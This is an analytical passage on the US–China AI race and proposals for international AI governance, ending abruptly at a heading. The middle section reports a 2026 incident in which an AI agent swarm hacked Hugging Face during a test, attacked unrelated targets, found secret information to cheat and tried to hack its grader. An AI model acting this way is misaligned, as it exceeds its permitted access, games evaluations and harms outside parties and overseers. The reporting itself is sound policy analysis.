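Sarah Kreps disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. AI might, for example, help leaders read each other's intentions correctly and monitor arms agreements. That is possible, but leaders would first have to trust the AI's judgement, and racing would give them less time to find out whether they should.

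The two critiques also differ in their remedies. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see a role for cooperation but doubt that restrictions could last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. They have more hope for safety research, which one country can do alone and then share. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since a Soviet accident would have hurt Americans too. AI safety methods may be harder to share than these locks, because a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

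### What if only one side sees the danger?

The trust dilemma depends on both governments seeing the danger similarly. Suppose state A expects superintelligence to be easy to control and values racing alone at 4, while state B fears an accident and values it at 2. The other payoffs are the same as in the first section. A races whatever B does. B would prefer that both hold back, but it knows that A will race, and it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. One optimistic government is enough to make both race, and inspections would not help, because A would race even if it knew B was holding back.

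Governments disagree about the danger, and officials within one government may disagree too. Trump speaks of AI as something that one country will win. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in his White House, as calling imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Experts are also divided. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because other states could take countermeasures. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack and the winner of the race gains less.

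Katzke and Futerman can reply that a government which doubts the power of superintelligence has no reason to race for it, while one that believes in its power should be afraid of it. This covers the extremes well, but not the cases in between. For example, an advantage in finding flaws in a rival's software could be worth competing for without being decisive, and that competition would be less dangerous. Much of Dodge and Hochberg's argument is about such advantages. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, so their critique does not apply to most of today's competition.

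### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They worried that people would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. Later critics have explained how talk of a race could have these effects.

Framing AI development as a winner-takes-all race makes the prize look larger, so almost any amount of spending seems justified. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

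The larger the prize, the more competitors fear coming second. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The Pentagon's yearly budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, although it would surely have grown somewhat anyway as the technology improved.

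Once people believe that national survival is at stake, restraint starts to look disloyal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the resulting attitude the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should win first and deal with the risks later. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI in 2026, at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Sanders can ignore such accusations, but a junior official or a researcher who depends on government grants may keep quiet to avoid them.

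People in China also hear American talk of a race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. If those people lose the argument, China speeds up, and the Americans who warned of a race seem to have been right.

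The evidence for this process is mainly quotations and individual episodes, which show that companies and officials use the race argument but not how often it changes a decision. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In 2025 supporters of a ban on state AI laws ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. A better test would be an experiment in which people judged the same rule with and without a mention of China.

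Politicians have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials who expected AGI to decide the race tried to deny China advanced chips. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as having the world run on American technology and argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. This suggests that people often decide what they want first and then cite the race as a reason. Transformer is not neutral on this either. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

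Abiri also argues that sacrificing regulation achieves very little, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That figure may exaggerate the change, since two models can have similar test scores even if one reached that level months earlier. Abiri is more convincing in arguing that a lead of months is a poor reason to give up safety rules for years.

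### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the factual basis of the race story. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, it concludes that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

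Chinese policy gives this view considerable support. According to Transformer, the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

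But China is competing for leadership in AI more generally. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". According to Abiri, Chinese regulators dropped a proposed licence requirement for generative AI in 2023, which observers attributed to a wish to support the industry. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, even if their government has not made it a priority.

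China's apparent restraint may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, more chips could change their plans. A secret programme would not appear in a published strategy, so Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing in public.

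### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have raced before against rivals that were not racing, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. The physicist Leo Szilard, who initiated the letter, feared that Germany would build one first, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and spending on it reached about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in the peak year. But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a comparable effort. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

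Fifteen years later, American politicians were worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In 1958 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the United States hurried to build its own. But in 1961 a new intelligence estimate showed that the Soviet Union had no such force. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the air force, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States about forty.

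In both cases, well-informed people misjudged a rival and sped up the development of a very dangerous weapon. The Soviet case better supports the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Germany never joined the race that the Americans thought they were in, but the Soviet Union copied the American bomb with the help of spies and later built the large missile force that the Americans had wrongly thought it had. It might have done both anyway. Soviet leaders also encouraged the mistake about missiles, with Nikita Khrushchev boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages".

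The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since nobody in 1939 could rule one out and a German monopoly would have been a catastrophe. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American analysts did when they expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb that it tested after four years. But a race is hard to stop once the reason for it has gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on the bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. A government that starts an AI sprint out of fear of China would therefore do well to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

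### Competition under any name

An obvious reply to the critics is that the competition is real, whatever people call it, as the fight for customers, the export controls and the Chinese hacking described earlier show. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the American defence think tank CNAS, predicted many arms races rather than one between the United States and China, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine. *Killer Apps* (2019), also from CNAS, nonetheless warned that the arms-race narrative rests on a misunderstanding of the risks of AI and adds new ones.

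The two articles are compatible, because a real competition can take different forms, and the way people describe it affects which form they prepare for. A government that expects a finish line will put its money and best researchers into reaching it first, and will treat every month of safety testing as lost time. A government that expects a long competition over who makes the best use of AI has time for the testing and more reason to invest in training and power grids. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that Chinese labs would probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. This argument depends on how the technology spreads, and it would be wrong if a small lead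 became decisive, whatever the competition is called.

### Does warning of a race speed it up?

Publicly criticizing the race may also make it worse. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, reports a friend's worry that governments would start racing earlier if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known. Convincing a government that superintelligence is dangerous usually requires convincing it that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, which is also the main reason to want it first. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the armed forces might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They mostly thought not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

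Tomasik guessed that the danger of speaking openly was modest. Powerful AI was already familiar from films, and governments could not work out how to verify limits on a technology they knew nothing about. He also thought that governments with decades to prepare would be more likely to negotiate and less likely to panic, since most AI research was public and a country lost little by waiting. If open discussion turned out to be harmful, people could still promote international cooperation for other reasons, without mentioning AI.

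His friend's worry was at least partly justified. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whom Transformer connects with the American chip controls of 2022, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford University. Some of the people who took the dangers of AI most seriously seem to have helped bring about a policy that made China more suspicious. But silence would probably not have kept governments out of AI for long, because the release of ChatGPT a month after the controls showed everyone what the technology could do. Tomasik's hope for early negotiations now looks less realistic, since the best models are private and waiting now has significant drawbacks.

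## The case for a global framework like the climate regime

Some of the people calling for global AI rules run the companies that are competing to build the technology. One of them, Google's Sundar Pichai, made the best-known comparison with climate policy when he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2020 that "AI is no different from the climate". According to Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020), he thought countries would have to work together on international agreements similar to the Paris accord. Earlier that week, he had written in the Financial Times that AI was too important not to regulate.

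### Pichai's argument at Davos

The news site Verdict gives more of his reasoning, which comes down to four claims:

1. Everyone shares the harm that AI can do, just as everyone shares the climate.
2. No single country or group of countries can make AI safe on its own.
3. Because everyone faces the danger, countries' interests will converge.
4. A global agreement like the Paris one is therefore possible.

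Pichai's examples don't support the claim of shared harm very well. He cited biased systems and facial recognition, which makes mass surveillance easier. A government that uses it to watch its citizens mostly harms people in its own country. Engineered diseases and AI systems that escape human control are better examples, and they worry governments far more now than in 2020.

Pichai claimed that no group of countries can make AI safe, which is a stronger claim than he needed. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between their two governments could cover most of the danger for a while. Supporters of a global framework can reply that this coverage won't last, because published model weights spread everywhere and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year.

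The case depends mostly on the claim that interests will converge. Shared harm and the limits of national action explain why an agreement would be useful, but not why countries would sign it and comply. Pichai predicted "a common gravitational pull regardless of who you are", reasoning that countries couldn't otherwise achieve peace and prosperity. The ten-country example in the first section shows the difficulty, since each country does best by letting the others cut their emissions.

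The pull against making a cut is weaker when more of the damage falls on the country that causes it. In the example, a cut costs a country 4 units and brings it only 1. If the cut brought it 5, the country would make it without a treaty. Some AI dangers may work this way, because a system that escapes its makers' control could do its first damage in the country that built it. Pichai's optimism is more plausible for those dangers than for AI-guided weapons, which a government builds to hurt someone else.

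He also appealed to the values that democratic countries share, and was encouraged by the similarities between early AI principles from the United States, Europe and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Such values could bring the United States and the EU together, but a framework that includes China has to be based on a danger that all its members face. Even in climate policy, shared values had less influence than he suggested. In November 2019, two months before he spoke, the United States had formally notified the UN that it was leaving the Paris Agreement.

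### Common rules for a different reason

Five years later, at the Paris summit, Pichai still wanted rules that were "aligned across countries", but for a different reason. The transcript of his speech, Pichai (2025), in *The AI Action Summit*, does not mention the climate comparison. He argued instead that AI can't flourish if every region has different rules, and said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". He thought governments should fill gaps in existing laws and avoid writing wholly new ones.

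These two reasons for common rules lead to different requirements. Rules meant for safety have to be strict enough to prevent harm, while rules meant to save companies from complying with many different laws could be weak, as long as they were the same everywhere. Google also had more to lose by 2025, when it expected to invest about $75 billion in a single year. Pichai's speech to a summit about investment does not prove that he had changed his mind about safety, and he did mention deepfakes and inaccurate answers as problems to solve.

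Another of Google's promises shows how competition can weaken a voluntary limit. In 2020, as Bloomberg News noted, the company's AI principles ruled out work on weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025, a few days before Pichai's speech, and its explanation referred to a global competition for AI leadership. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was one of the two executives who signed the explanation.

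### An IPCC for AI

In October 2023, shortly before the first AI safety summit in Britain, Hassabis told The Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said governments had taken too long to coordinate on the climate and could not risk the same delay with AI. He wanted to start with something like the IPCC, followed by an international research centre for AI safety and perhaps one day an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

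In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI counterpart to the IPCC. They argued that lawmakers needed to understand the technology before they could regulate it well. With several policy experts, they then published a plan for an International Panel on AI Safety. Its independent experts would regularly report to governments on AI's capabilities, risks and likely development, but the panel would not make policy.

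The IPCC works in a similar way. It does no research of its own, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a summary finds it hard to dispute the findings later.

A panel addresses a problem that inspections can't solve. In the previous section's example, both sides raced even if only one government thought superintelligence would be easy to control. If experts whom both governments trusted found strong evidence of danger, the optimistic government might change its mind. If the experts disagreed, or found that the danger was smaller than feared, the panel would do little to slow anyone down.

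AI experts would also depend on AI companies for information more than climate scientists depend on oil producers. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but only a developer and the people it gives access can study an unreleased model. A panel that read only published research would be describing older models. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 now faces this problem.

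### Conventions, protocols and pledges

According to Harvard International Review, most experts who compare AI with climate change want a body like the IPCC rather than a treaty. Such a body is the easiest part of the climate regime to copy, since a scientific report does not restrict anybody. Two other parts of the regime could also serve as models, but they would require more of governments.

One option is a framework convention with later protocols. States first agree on a general aim, regular meetings and a way of reporting to each other, then negotiate specific limits, as they did with the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. An AI convention might commit states to prevent catastrophic misuse and report serious accidents. A protocol on biological weapons could follow quickly, while one on large training runs could wait until inspectors had the tools to check them. Governments wouldn't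 have to settle the hardest question first, but they might never get to it.

In the other model, used by the Paris Agreement, each country makes its own pledge and submits it to review. A country might pledge to test every large model for its ability to help make biological weapons, publish the results and tighten the rules every two years. Other countries would then compare its pledge with their own. China could keep its system of registration and security assessments, and the United States could rely on audits, as long as each explained what it did. Pledges also make it easier for a suspicious government to join, because it decides for itself what to give up.

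Harvard International Review describes how such pledges go wrong. Some governments promise too little, others promise what they can't deliver, and few want to criticise a neighbour when their own record is poor. AI pledges would have the further weakness that governments have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas climate pledges can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Almost any country could claim to have kept a pledge to test its models carefully.

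A worldwide framework would also have to offer something to countries that have no frontier models to limit. The United Nations has compared AI with the climate on this point, because the costs of climate policy fall unevenly and poorer countries need help to meet them. Some countries without frontier models may fear that limits on AI will keep them from catching up. They might sign in exchange for access to models, computing power or training, much as poorer countries have long asked for money and technology in climate talks. Richer countries would then pay for an agreement that restricts their own companies, which is hard to justify to voters.

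### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies asked for more than reports and pledges. They wanted to slow the technology down.

The timing owed a lot to events that summer. In July, an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, during a test. OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information that would let it cheat, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of the risk of cyberattacks. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he accused Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with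 our lives". Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped, because less careful people would take their place if they stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting progress or the training of new models.

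Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

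Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He writes that the models of 2023 were too weak for extra time to help much, and that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well.

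### From evaluators to a speed limit

Amodei's plan has three steps, and he does not insist that they happen in order.

Each leading company would host embedded evaluators, outside experts such as the testing organisation METR, with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once and offered the evaluators desks, badges and laptops. Parekh (2026), in *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did*, adds that they would have the right to publish their findings. This also matters for international agreements, because a country that can't check its own companies has little evidence of compliance to show a rival.

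One proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. They would need their governments' help because of competition law.

Under global coordination, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei thinks that a country could slow down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" with little loss of strategic advantage, and that doing so would make everyone much safer.

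He models the speed limit on the Cold War's missile treaties, which capped the number of weapons but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties needed only two countries and set the same kind of limit for both. They have little in common with Pichai's model, the Paris Agreement, which needs nearly every country to take part and lets each choose its own goal.

### A slowdown no longer than the lead

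Amodei writes that if democracies slow down alone by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

This limit makes the international step much more important than it looks in a list of three. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in the United States in January 2028 and in China seven months later, in August. American companies could delay it until August at most. That is a little over half of the year Amodei hopes for, and less than a third of two years. To delay it until January 2030, they would need China to wait 17 months as well. With the newer estimate of a 93-day gap, the companies could wait only until April 2028.

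American companies may be able to wait longer than the length of their lead. Chinese developers catch up partly by training on the outputs of American models, so they might also slow down if those models stopped improving. It is unclear by how much, and the fastest developers might not slow down at all.

The United States could also try to lengthen its lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Anthropic therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling advanced chips to adversaries and a law requiring tests of frontier models.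 Tighter controls could give safety researchers more time, but they would also increase Beijing's suspicion of such plans. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", according to *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026).

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies, such as through AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require minerals, factories and engineers, so a slightly better model would not decide a war. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese government. This second objection is weaker, because Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI,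 and that domination is the danger if they keep control.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the slowdown would be far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than any American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. By Amodei's reasoning, such a pause would risk the lead before anyone knew whether China would respond. But if Lifland is right about the time needed, a plan that never slows by more than the lead would also need China's cooperation to make AI safe.

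### Nine hours of agreement

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how quickly Amodei's rivals agreed with him. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and also promised to let in outside evaluators. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work.

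It was remarkable that four competitors agreed on anything so costly, at least in public. Musk's support is the least reliable guide to what he will do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that July he launched his own AI company. Anthropic is also a major customer of his data centres. Altman made a more tangible concession when he announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do, though a company can have several reasons to delay a listing.

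Other industry leaders were divided. In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with Amodei, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. The companies could act alone on evaluators, but the rest of the plan needed governments, and neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to it.

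There was also a political reason to speak up. The American midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that a voluntary slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

### What the executives asked of the Security Council

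On 23 September, eleven days after the essay, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said the most important decisions should not be left to laboratories in San Francisco and that this would require countries to cooperate, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

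Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what each of them wanted. The table's right-hand column matches each request with an existing arrangement it roughly resembles.

| Speaker | Request | Similar arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |
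| Amodei | Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments | Arms-control inspections |
| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents | Aircraft certification; the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks | Shared rules for counting greenhouse gases |
| Altman | Fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses | Cybersecurity warning networks |
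| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | Air-accident investigations |

Only Altman's request for common measurements closely resembles climate policy, and it would supply the unit of measurement that AI pledges lack. Most of the other requests are closer to arms control or to the way airlines and nuclear plants deal with accidents. They also require less of governments than a slowdown does. A government can report an incident without giving up any of its lead, and it has reason to if it wants warnings from others in return.

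A ban on using AI for biological weapons would add little to governments' existing obligations, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons. It could still matter if it required governments to make AI companies stop their customers from using AI to develop biological weapons. That would be much harder with open-weight models.

The executives held very different views on openness. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, said the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He asked for more open-source AI and warned against frightening stories about the technology. His business depends on open models, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's depend mostly on closed ones. A framework that everyone at the meeting could support would have to leave out openness or treat the most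 dangerous models differently.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. On the night the essay was published, David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI chief in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should do so without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a trick to influence the elections.

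Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thought the companies wanted an exemption from competition law so that they could "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace their liability for harmful products. He also questioned METR's independence. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

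Daring a company to slow down by itself ignores the problem Benton described. But the challenge is fair for the parts of the plan that a company can carry out without others. Altman accepted as much when he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption to work on safety.

The worry about a cartel is also reasonable, because companies that agree to delay better products might agree to keep prices high and newcomers out too. A government could avoid most of this by setting the limit itself, in a law that applied to every large developer. The limit would still favour whichever company was ahead when it took effect, and in September 2026 the leader was arguably Anthropic.

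Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a similar charge from the opposite political direction. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, since the government would force competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there and can punish the bank. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk will sooner or later apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. A right to publish would help, but an evaluator who can lose access at any time may hesitate to use it.

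In place of the companies' plan, Karpf wants the government to enforce rules, while Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. The advantage of liability is that courts look at actual harm and nobody needs permission to release a model. It works less well for a catastrophe. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $2 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it as careful as it should be. Victims would also struggle to collect from a developer in another country.

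### What the companies have done since

By Parekh's account, nobody had slowed down a week after the essay. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf takes this as a sign that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, and notes that the company was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun working with the company. He also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Requiring evaluators by law would meet part of Karpf's objection. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken its first voluntary steps towards these principles, but he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and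 undesirable".

In the new essay, Amodei also answers Sacks on liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules than Congress. A company that only wanted to escape liability and have one convenient national rule would not ask for this. But he wants companies to be liable only if they fail to take reasonable care. The European Union will go further by applying strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, so people harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that the company was careless.

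Sacks was not persuaded, and in October he complained about a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would treat any model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks warned that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, which many start-ups could afford. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold over time, so the problem is a reason to amend such a bill rather than reject it.

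Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports much of what Amodei proposes, has a more basic objection to his strategy of leading the industry and setting an example for others to copy. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so if the example isn't good enough, the main effect is a faster race. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Of Amodei's five proposals, the speed limit would hurt Anthropic the most, because it would restrict frontier companies long before it affected start-ups. Anthropic's response to a bill that sets a specific limit will be a better test of its motives than either essay.

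## The case for inspected limits, deterrence or narrow pacts

Under a Paris-style agreement, each government chooses its own limits and faces little worse than criticism if it misses them. Some people who want international restraint think this is much too weak for a technology with military value. A country that secretly breaks an AI pledge might gain a weapon its rivals lack, whereas one that breaks a climate pledge adds a little to everyone's warming, including its own. These critics favor arms control, in which rivals accept limits and check on each other, or deterrence, in which they threaten each other. Their proposals range from a world inspectorate to regular talks between two governments.

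### An inspectorate like the nuclear one

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* an international authority for superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than people. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually have to answer to the authority. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

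Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say. More than three years before Amodei proposed a speed limit, the three also suggested that governments could cap how fast frontier capability grows each year. They did not want to stop superintelligence altogether. They thought that would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

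António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea within weeks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the main objection. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large programmes that even governments struggle to hide, whereas most of what goes into AI, apart from the most advanced chips, spreads easily. Private companies lead AI development and have little reason to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union also came to accept limits because each feared that the other could destroy it, and AI has not yet created a comparable fear.

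The point about materials is weaker than it looks, since OpenAI's proposal covers only the largest projects, which do need the most advanced chips. The point about fear is harder to answer. Inspectors can only check promises governments have already made. Most members of the IAEA have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did not say what governments would promise about superintelligence, apart from meeting safety standards that nobody had written. It also gave no number for the threshold above which projects would be covered.

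### A treaty that caps training

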